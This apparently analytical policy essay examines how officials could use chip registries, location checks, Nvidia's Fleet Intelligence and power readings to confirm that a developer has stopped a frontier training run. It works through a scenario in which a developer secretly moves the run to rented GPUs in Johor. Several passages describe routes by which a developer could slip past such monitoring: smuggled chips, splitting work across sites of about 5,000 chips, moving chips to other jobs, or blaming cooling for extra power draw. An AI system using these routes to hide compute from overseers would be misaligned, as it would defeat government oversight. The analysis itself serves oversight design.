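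In January 2026 the United States issued rules allowing Nvidia to sell the more powerful H200 to approved customers in China, Newsday reported. Tang and Tran (2026) wrote in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* that the sales would help Chinese companies train frontier models in the short term but did not appear to be changing China's push to replace American chips with its own. In July the Chinese embassy objected to the plan to add the Chip Security Act and two other bills to the defense bill, Chow reported. In October, banned B300 GPUs turned up in the network of state-owned China Telecom, according to Tom's Hardware.

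China was therefore trying to stop relying on American chips even when it could buy some of them legally, and some users there were still getting banned ones. The Chip Security Act probably wouldn't change either much.

It could have a larger effect in countries whose companies can choose between American and Chinese suppliers. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy argues that concerns about privacy, security and performance could push those buyers toward Chinese chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act* counters that without a way to verify locations, BIS has to choose between restricting exports broadly, which also drives buyers to Chinese suppliers, and letting smuggling continue.

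Comments from Richard Rudometkin, an executive whose company sells servers in Malaysia, offer some support for that reply. He told Martin that honest customers who had already passed background checks now face "an entirely new layer of compliance". He worried about "vilifying an entire region" but was willing to adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped customers get chips. This is one salesman's view, but it suggests some buyers would accept monitoring in return for easier access to chips.

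For now, buyers who want Chinese chips may struggle to get enough of them. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund puts Huawei's output at 200,000 AI chips a year, against estimated Chinese demand for 1.8 million H20s, though Huawei may be making more by now. As supply grows, more buyers will be able to choose chips that don't respond to American landmark servers or appear in an American registry. Officials could therefore learn more from a fairly lenient system that most buyers accepted than from a strict one that many avoided.

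### Collecting less data

AI developers have business reasons to keep their chips' locations secret. A competitor could use location records to work out how much computing power a developer had, where it was expanding and perhaps when it was preparing a large training run. The CAIS Action Fund points out that chip operators already collect power readings that could reveal training schedules. But a company that lets its cloud provider have those readings may still not want a regulator to have them.

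The simplest way to protect customers is to store only the answer the export rule requires. GeoComply advertises that it can check whether a device is in its declared jurisdiction, a high-risk region or a country of concern. For the GPU in Johor that replied to Singapore in 5 milliseconds, the operator could record "not in China" and the date, then delete the reply time, so that anyone who stole the record would learn almost nothing about where the GPU was.

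The operator would also have to limit the questions, because someone allowed to ask about every country could rule out all but Malaysia and its neighbors.

Similar limits could apply to reports on what chips are doing. Belfield suggests giving auditors of the largest data centers anonymized usage reports. One method he describes sends challenges to randomly chosen chips. If a chip doesn't respond in time, it may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use, but not what it is computing.

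Collecting so little data would make the system much less useful in an emergency. If 100,000 GPUs were all recorded as "not in China", officials couldn't tell whether they were in one building or spread across 50 countries.

One compromise would be to divide the data between two organizations. An auditor could keep the reply times for 90 days under code numbers, while a separate registry held the owners' names and addresses. Officials would need a legal order to combine the two sets of records, and the auditor would log each use so that customers could learn of it later. A thief would have to break into both organizations to link the reply times to owners and addresses. Both would need staff on call at all hours, or an urgent request on a Friday evening might have to wait until Monday.

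## What officials could see in the first hours of an emergency

Suppose that at noon the US government orders a developer to stop a training run. The run has been going for 20 days on 100,000 H100s at a known site in Texas. The developer says it has complied, but one of its employees has told officials that the work is continuing somewhere in Southeast Asia. The employee is right. A company the developer controls is renting 20,000 B200s from a local neocloud in Johor, where a copy of the partly trained model arrived that morning.

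At the speeds used earlier, the Texas cluster had performed about 6.9 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP when the order came. The Johor cluster is a little under half as fast and would need about another 20 days to bring the total to 10<sup>26</sup>. Each day of delay lets the developer complete about another 1.6% of the run. If officials only wanted to keep the model below 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, they could act a day later and still succeed.

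Officials would have far less time if they thought the model was already dangerous. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in under half an hour. Including the data needed to resume training would make the transfer several times longer, but it could still finish by the evening.

### Ten minutes, one hour and one day

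What officials could learn depends on which of two reporting systems is in place. In the first, the Chip Security Act's rules are in force and Commerce accepts audits twice a year. In the second, the Fleet Intelligence requirement that Nvidia announced on November 30, 2026, has taken effect, and the Johor neocloud has already enrolled.

The third is a hypothetical rule requiring every cluster of more than 5,000 accelerators, in the United States or abroad, to report its location, power draw and activity every five minutes. The signed reports go to a government office staffed around the clock, and the operator must also name the customer. No government has such a rule, and signed activity records that resist tampering probably couldn't exist before mid-2028.

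The times below are rough estimates. They assume that officials start telephoning people as soon as they issue the order.

| Time since the order | Chip Security Act with audits | Fleet Intelligence | Hypothetical reporting rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten minutes | Texas: the developer's word. Abroad: audit reports up to six months old | Texas: the developer's word. Abroad: Nvidia has readings from Johor, but officials have probably not reached anyone who can share them | Texas: whether power and activity have fallen. Abroad: a list of busy clusters, including Johor |
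| One hour | Texas: perhaps a reading from the electricity supplier. Abroad: the owners of the largest exported clusters, if Commerce kept a registry | Texas: perhaps a reading from the electricity supplier. Abroad: which enrolled clusters are busy and which neoclouds run them, if Nvidia cooperates | Texas: whether the supplier's reading matches the signed reports. Abroad: the name of the company renting the Johor cluster |
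| One day | Texas: an inspector's report. Abroad: video walkthroughs of a few sites, chosen mostly by guesswork | Texas: an inspector's report. Abroad: the Johor neocloud's customer records, if it agrees to share them | Texas: an inspector's report. Abroad: a visit to the Johor site, if Malaysia agrees |

Under the first two arrangements, officials learn nothing about Texas from the chips. The Act does not cover chips in the United States, and Nvidia's requirement applies only to foreign neoclouds. The developer might use Fleet Intelligence voluntarily and offer to share its dashboard, but officials would then be relying on the company they were investigating.

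Fleet Intelligence covers just over 100,000 GPUs, so a busy cluster of 20,000 in Johor could be nearly a fifth of the total. An Nvidia engineer who sorted the enrolled sites by size and activity would find it quickly, but only if the developer had rented from an enrolled neocloud. Nvidia's requirement wouldn't have applied to an American cloud company's data center in Malaysia.

The next table scores each arrangement on the five questions from the first section, based only on what the reporting system could show within a day without help from inspectors or electricity companies.

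| Question | Chip Security Act with audits | Fleet Intelligence | Hypothetical reporting rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which large groups of chips exist? | Partly: exported ones, if Commerce keeps a registry | Partly: enrolled ones | Mostly: all but unregistered ones |
| Where are they? | Partly: where the last audit found them | Partly: a reported place, though Nvidia hasn't explained how it is determined | Mostly: a registered address and reply times that fit it |
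| Are they running? | No | Partly: unsigned readings from enrolled chips | Mostly: signed readings |
| What are they running? | No | Partly: a guess from power and activity | Partly: a better guess, which officials can compare with the operator's explanation |
| For whom? | No: at most the owner | No: the neocloud, but not its customer | Mostly: the customer, which may be a shell company |

The last question matters most in this case because the Johor cluster looks like any other busy cluster until somebody connects its customer to the developer in Texas. Even under the hypothetical rule, officials would get only the name of a subsidiary and would still have to find out who controlled it. A neocloud that had checked its customer's ownership before renting out 20,000 GPUs could save them most of that hour.

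Smuggled chips could defeat all three arrangements. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, points to trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia. At $35,000 each, that would be about 86,000 chips. If the developer had rented smuggled chips, no registry would list the second site and no one would receive reports from it.

### How much computing power each system covers

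Voltgrid News noted that Nvidia did not publish a total for its installed chips, so the figure of 100,000 enrolled GPUs can't by itself show what share of installed chips is enrolled. Estimates from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, allow a rough calculation. Epoch AI counts computing power in H100 equivalents, the number of H100s that would match a group of chips' peak speed, usually in 8-bit arithmetic.

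Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google held about 5 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly 25% of the world's total. The total was therefore about 20 million. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, computing capacity has recently grown 2.6-fold in a year. At that pace, the total would now be about 52 million:

*100,000 ÷ 52,000,000 ≈ 0.2%*

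That assumes every enrolled GPU is an H100. If they were all B200s, the share would be about 0.4%. Lambda, an American cloud company, told Converge Digest that it uses the service across its Hopper and Blackwell fleet, so some of the enrolled GPUs are probably in the United States. The share that would help officials look abroad is therefore probably smaller.

Most AI computing power is in places that export rules don't cover. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, which leaves about 18% for the rest of the world.

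| Group of chips | Share of world AI computing power | Nvidia's neocloud requirement | Chip Security Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the United States | 72% | Not covered | Not covered |
| In China | About 10% | Covers few if any | Covers only legal exports of American chips |
| Everywhere else | About 18% | Covers Nvidia GPUs at foreign neoclouds | Covers chips exported, resold or moved after the rule takes effect |
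| Google's own chips, in any country | Almost 20% at the end of 2025 | Not covered | Covers only exported ones |

The last row overlaps with the others. Google designs its own accelerators, called TPUs, which Epoch AI estimates amounted to almost 4 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. In the third quarter of 2026, the chip company Broadcom shipped TPUs equivalent to another 2 million H100s, twice as much as in the second quarter. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's chips account for over 60% of all AI computing power, and Google's and Amazon's make up much of the rest. So even if every Nvidia GPU in the world were enrolled in Fleet Intelligence, officials could still be missing more than a third of the world's AI computing power.

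Officials would not see Chinese chips either. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. This is lower than the 10% in the table because it counts chips by owner rather than by where they landed, and it excludes smuggled chips. Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the main source of AI computing power in China, at least by rated speed, and it has no reason to make its chips respond to American landmark servers. For now, the largest Chinese clusters are probably too small to match the largest American ones. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

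### Why the largest runs fall outside an export system

Most of the companies that do the largest training runs are American, and so are most of their biggest sites. Epoch AI names Colossus 1, the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta and Meta's Prometheus, all in the United States, among the data centers that have held the record for computing capacity since August 2024. The Chip Security Act's requirements begin when a chip leaves the country. Many of the chips at these sites were imported, since most advanced chips are made in Taiwan, but importing a chip does not trigger the requirements.

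The Texas cluster in this case would have equaled the world's largest AI data center in September 2024, when Colossus 1 had 100,000 H100 equivalents. The capacity of the largest site has doubled about every seven months since, which implies that it is now well over a million H100 equivalents. A cluster of 100,000 H100s could now be part of a larger complex.

The leading developers also have many other places to continue a training run. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates of the computing power five of them used in December 2025.

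| Developer | H100 equivalents used, December 2025 | The Texas cluster as a share |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 6% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 6% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 8% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 10% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 16% |

A developer as large as OpenAI could replace the stopped cluster with about 6% of the capacity it had a year ago. It would have little need to move the job to Johor, and would be less likely to be discovered if it used another American site, where neither the Act nor Nvidia's requirement would reveal anything. Officials with only an export-based system might search abroad simply because that was where they had data.

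Officials would learn more about which large clusters exist from a public website, Epoch AI's data center explorer. It covers 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power, at least a hundred times the share enrolled in Fleet Intelligence. It doesn't show what any site is doing today, and a developer that wanted to hide would avoid the listed sites. But officials could use it before an emergency to prepare a list of operators and electricity suppliers to call.

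### Confirming that a run has stopped

Chips reply to a landmark server in the same way whether they are idle or busy, so replies from every H100 in Texas at 12:10 would be no evidence that the training run had stopped. To tell whether it had, officials would need readings of power use or chip activity.

Power is the easier of the two to check from outside. An H100 can draw up to 700 watts, so the Texas site's 100,000 can draw 70 megawatts. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that a data center usually draws roughly twice the rated power of its AI chips, because of its other equipment. The Texas site could draw about 140 megawatts at full load, and the Johor site, with 20,000 B200s at 1,000 watts each, about 40. If the run stopped, the Texas figure should fall by tens of megawatts within minutes. Idle servers and cooling systems would still use electricity, so officials would need to know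 the site's normal idle level.

A developer's ordinary work would make it harder for officials to tell whether a training run had stopped. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI divided its computing power in 2025 about evenly between research and serving users. In 2024, most of its research computing went to experiments rather than final training runs. A developer that had to stop one run would naturally move the chips to other jobs, and the site's power draw would hardly change. Officials would then have to distinguish the permitted jobs from the forbidden one, which is hard to do reliably even with good telemetry.

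Officials could avoid much of this problem by ordering the developer to leave a set number of chips idle, for example 100,000 GPUs. That is fairly easy to verify, whereas it is hard to verify that a developer has stopped training a particular model. Idling the chips would cost the developer more, because it couldn't use them to serve customers in the meantime, but that may be acceptable for a few days in an emergency.

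Ordering the developer to switch the chips off would be safer in one respect, because a chip without power can't train anything. But it also can't send readings, so officials working remotely couldn't tell it from a chip that somebody had disconnected from the monitor. They would need the electricity supplier or someone in the building to confirm that the power was off. If the GPUs stay on, idle and reporting, any new activity should show up in the next reading. According to Converge Digest, Fleet Intelligence can send custom alerts by email and Slack, so a cooperative operator could set one to warn officials if the chips became busy again.

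A partial stop is harder to detect. If the developer idled 90,000 GPUs and kept 10,000 working, the site would draw up to about 14 megawatts more than its idle level. A meter would show this, but the developer could blame cooling or maintenance. Officials could ask for readings from each row of servers, since cooling or maintenance would be a hard way to explain 10,000 GPUs working at full load in one part of the building.

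None of this would show whether the run had stopped in Johor. The company that carried that morning's transfer of several terabytes to Malaysia would have some record of it, which might offer a clue. Large transfers between data centers are common, though, so the records would help officials decide where to look but wouldn't prove what was in the file.

### The operator, the electricity supplier and the inspector

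The operator can answer within minutes and knows more than anyone else. It can see which jobs are running, for which customer and on which machines. If the developer owns the site, the operator also has the strongest reason to mislead officials.

Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Officials could therefore question the cloud company as well as the developer. A cloud company would lose a large customer's goodwill by answering, but it would risk much more by helping to conceal a run the government had ordered to stop. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab mostly use chips owned by their parent companies, so officials would have no independent company to ask about those chips.

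An electricity supplier should be able to tell officials within an hour how much power a site is drawing, provided they know whom to call. Suppliers normally monitor customers of this size continuously and have no stake in the training run. But a meter at the edge of the property measures the whole site together. If the Texas cluster were part of a complex that drew a gigawatt, stopping it would lower the total by well under 14%, and more computing in another hall could hide the drop. A site with its own gas turbines or batteries could also keep running while its draw from the grid fell.

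An inspector could probably reach the Texas site within a few hours. Inspectors can check whether individual machines are working, ask staff to open the list of running jobs, and, with the right authority, have the power cut. A Malaysian official could reach the Johor site fastest, because BIS has few people abroad and an American inspector would need permission to enter. If Malaysia agreed at once, an official could arrive that afternoon. If it wanted to consider the evidence first, the visit would probably take more than a day to arrange.

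Officials should contact these people at the same time, because an operator's answer is much more useful when it can be compared with somebody else's. If the developer says that the cluster has been idle since 12:05 but the electricity supplier's meter shows 140 megawatts at 12:30, officials have a specific question to ask the developer and a reason to send an inspector.

Avellar and Grunewald recommend a similar combination for smuggling, with continuous location checks to detect problems first and inspections when something looks wrong. They would not make on-site inspections routine, because they take a lot of labor and money. But in an emergency involving one developer, there are few sites to inspect and the cost of a wasted trip hardly matters.

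### If the networks fail

An emergency over a dangerous AI model might also involve a large cyberattack, or millions of people might overload networks looking for news. Fleet Intelligence and the hypothetical rule both depend on data links. If those links failed, officials would stop receiving data from the Johor site and couldn't tell whether someone had cut it off deliberately. A training run inside a single building could continue because it doesn't need the internet.

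Overloaded networks would disrupt location checks before they disrupted activity reports, because location checks depend on fast responses, while a power reading is still useful if it arrives a minute late. A chip in Johor that normally responds to a server in Singapore in 5 milliseconds might take 60, and officials could no longer rule out that it was in China.

The reports themselves wouldn't need much capacity. If each of the 100,000 GPUs in Texas sent 1 kilobyte every five minutes, the whole site would need:

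*100,000 × 8,000 bits ÷ 300 seconds ≈ 2.7 million bits per second*

A household internet connection or a rooftop satellite terminal can carry the reports. A government that wanted them during a network failure could require large sites to have a satellite terminal. A link through a geostationary satellite adds about half a second to each round trip, which is far too much for measuring a chip's location, but officials would already know the site's address from the registry.

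Audits don't depend on the network, which is their one advantage here. A paper list of sites from last spring would be out of date, but officials could still send people to the addresses on it. Electricity suppliers often have their own communication lines for controlling the grid, so their readings might still be available if the public internet failed. It would help if officials had agreed beforehand on a way to reach the supplier's control room, such as a satellite phone.

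### Who could be made to answer

Officials would have clearer legal powers in Texas than in Johor, but they would have to improvise in both. The October 2023 executive order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from companies for national defense. While the order was in force, Belfield described it as requiring American companies to report to the government large data centers, frontier training runs and large foreign cloud jobs in data centers they owned. Officials in this case would want those reports on file. A president could issue another order under the same law, but drafting it could easily take longer than the first hour, and the company could challenge it in court.

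Officials could rely partly on a cloud company's goodwill to learn its customers' names. The Stored Communications Act allows, but doesn't require, a provider to give the government customer records without a court order if it believes in good faith that there is an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury. A cautious company lawyer might ask why the government thinks a training run is about to hurt someone, and officials would need a persuasive answer.

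It is less clear whether officials could demand Fleet Intelligence's readings from Nvidia. Nvidia describes the service as a way for customers to verify the identity and location of their products "for BIS audits". Voltgrid News pointed out that the announcement doesn't say whether BIS will get the data in other circumstances. A subpoena could take days. Nvidia might cooperate without one, and officials would at least know whom to call, because the company has created a position, vice president for global intelligence, to lead a team of former government employees. A written agreement to share readings in an emergency would be more dependable than voluntary cooperation.

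BIS's record-keeping rules would be of limited help. Avellar and Grunewald explain that the rules don't require companies to keep inventory logs, except for data centers in one trusted-buyer program. BIS can fine a foreign company without a court's help, but a criminal case requires an arrest and extradition, and either would come long after the training run. To get the Johor neocloud's customer records the same day, officials would need its consent, an existing license condition requiring it to share them, or an order from the Malaysian government.

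BIS's new rules on remote access are directly relevant to foreign clusters controlled from elsewhere, and Nvidia says it is applying them worldwide. But Nvidia also supports legislation to give the rules "statutory authorization", which suggests that their current legal basis may not be secure. If so, officials might have to defend that basis during an emergency.

The government has shown that it can act against an AI developer without a new law. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) describes how the Commerce Department used export controls on June 12, 2026, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on July 1. This is a useful precedent for speed, but not much of one for access to chip data, because anyone with an account can see that a model has been withdrawn, while a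 training run has no users who would notice if it stopped.

Some members of Congress want the government to have much broader powers. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The department would face the same problem as the officials in this case, but at every large cluster in the country, and would need a way to confirm that development had actually paused.

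### Tracking chips under an agreed halt

To verify an agreement to halt or limit large training runs, Scher and Thiergart recommend that countries focus on chips and their supply chain, which is narrow enough to watch, instead of searching for secret data centers. Secret sites may be hard to find, and improvements in distributed training, which splits one run among several places, will let many data centers act as one.

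Scher and Thiergart's plan for enforcing a limit on training starts with locating the chips. Inspectors then rule out sites that couldn't support a large run and check what the remaining ones are doing. While large runs are allowed, developers will probably do them in a few large data centers. Once an agreement prohibits them, Scher and Thiergart expect cheats to spread the work across smaller sites, perhaps of 5,000 chips each. Verifiers may have to monitor those too, which would make it harder to rule sites out.

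Officials have a reason to hurry in the first hours, because with more time the developer could spread its GPUs across several providers. It had 20,000 GPUs in one building in Johor because renting them together was convenient. With a few weeks' warning, it could have rented 5,000 from each of four neoclouds, and none of the rentals would have stood out. The hypothetical rule's threshold of 5,000 GPUs would be too high to catch all four.

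Estimates of how soon chip tracking could be ready depend on whom it has to stop. Avellar and Grunewald include delay-based location checks among the methods that governments could introduce in about a year. Scher and Thiergart want methods that can withstand well-funded governments trying to cheat, and conclude that the vast majority of those they survey need years of research first. A quicker option is to add a secure processor to existing chips, inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. The processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory or control which other chips it connects to. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years, which would make it ready to install by late 2028 if they began now.

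A registry could become useful sooner because the stock of chips grows so fast. If computing capacity keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, chips not yet sold will make up about 60% of the total in December 2027. A government that registered every new chip from today, but no existing ones, would have most of the world's AI computing power on its list within a year, provided the other chip-buying countries took part.

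Whistleblower programs and interviews, like inspections, need no new hardware. Scher and Thiergart also expect them to be effective, and think they can verify many kinds of claims, including claims about how a company develops its models. In the Texas case, officials knew to look for a second site only because an employee told them about it. A secure telephone line for such employees, with legal protection for callers, could be ready well before the first signed activity report.
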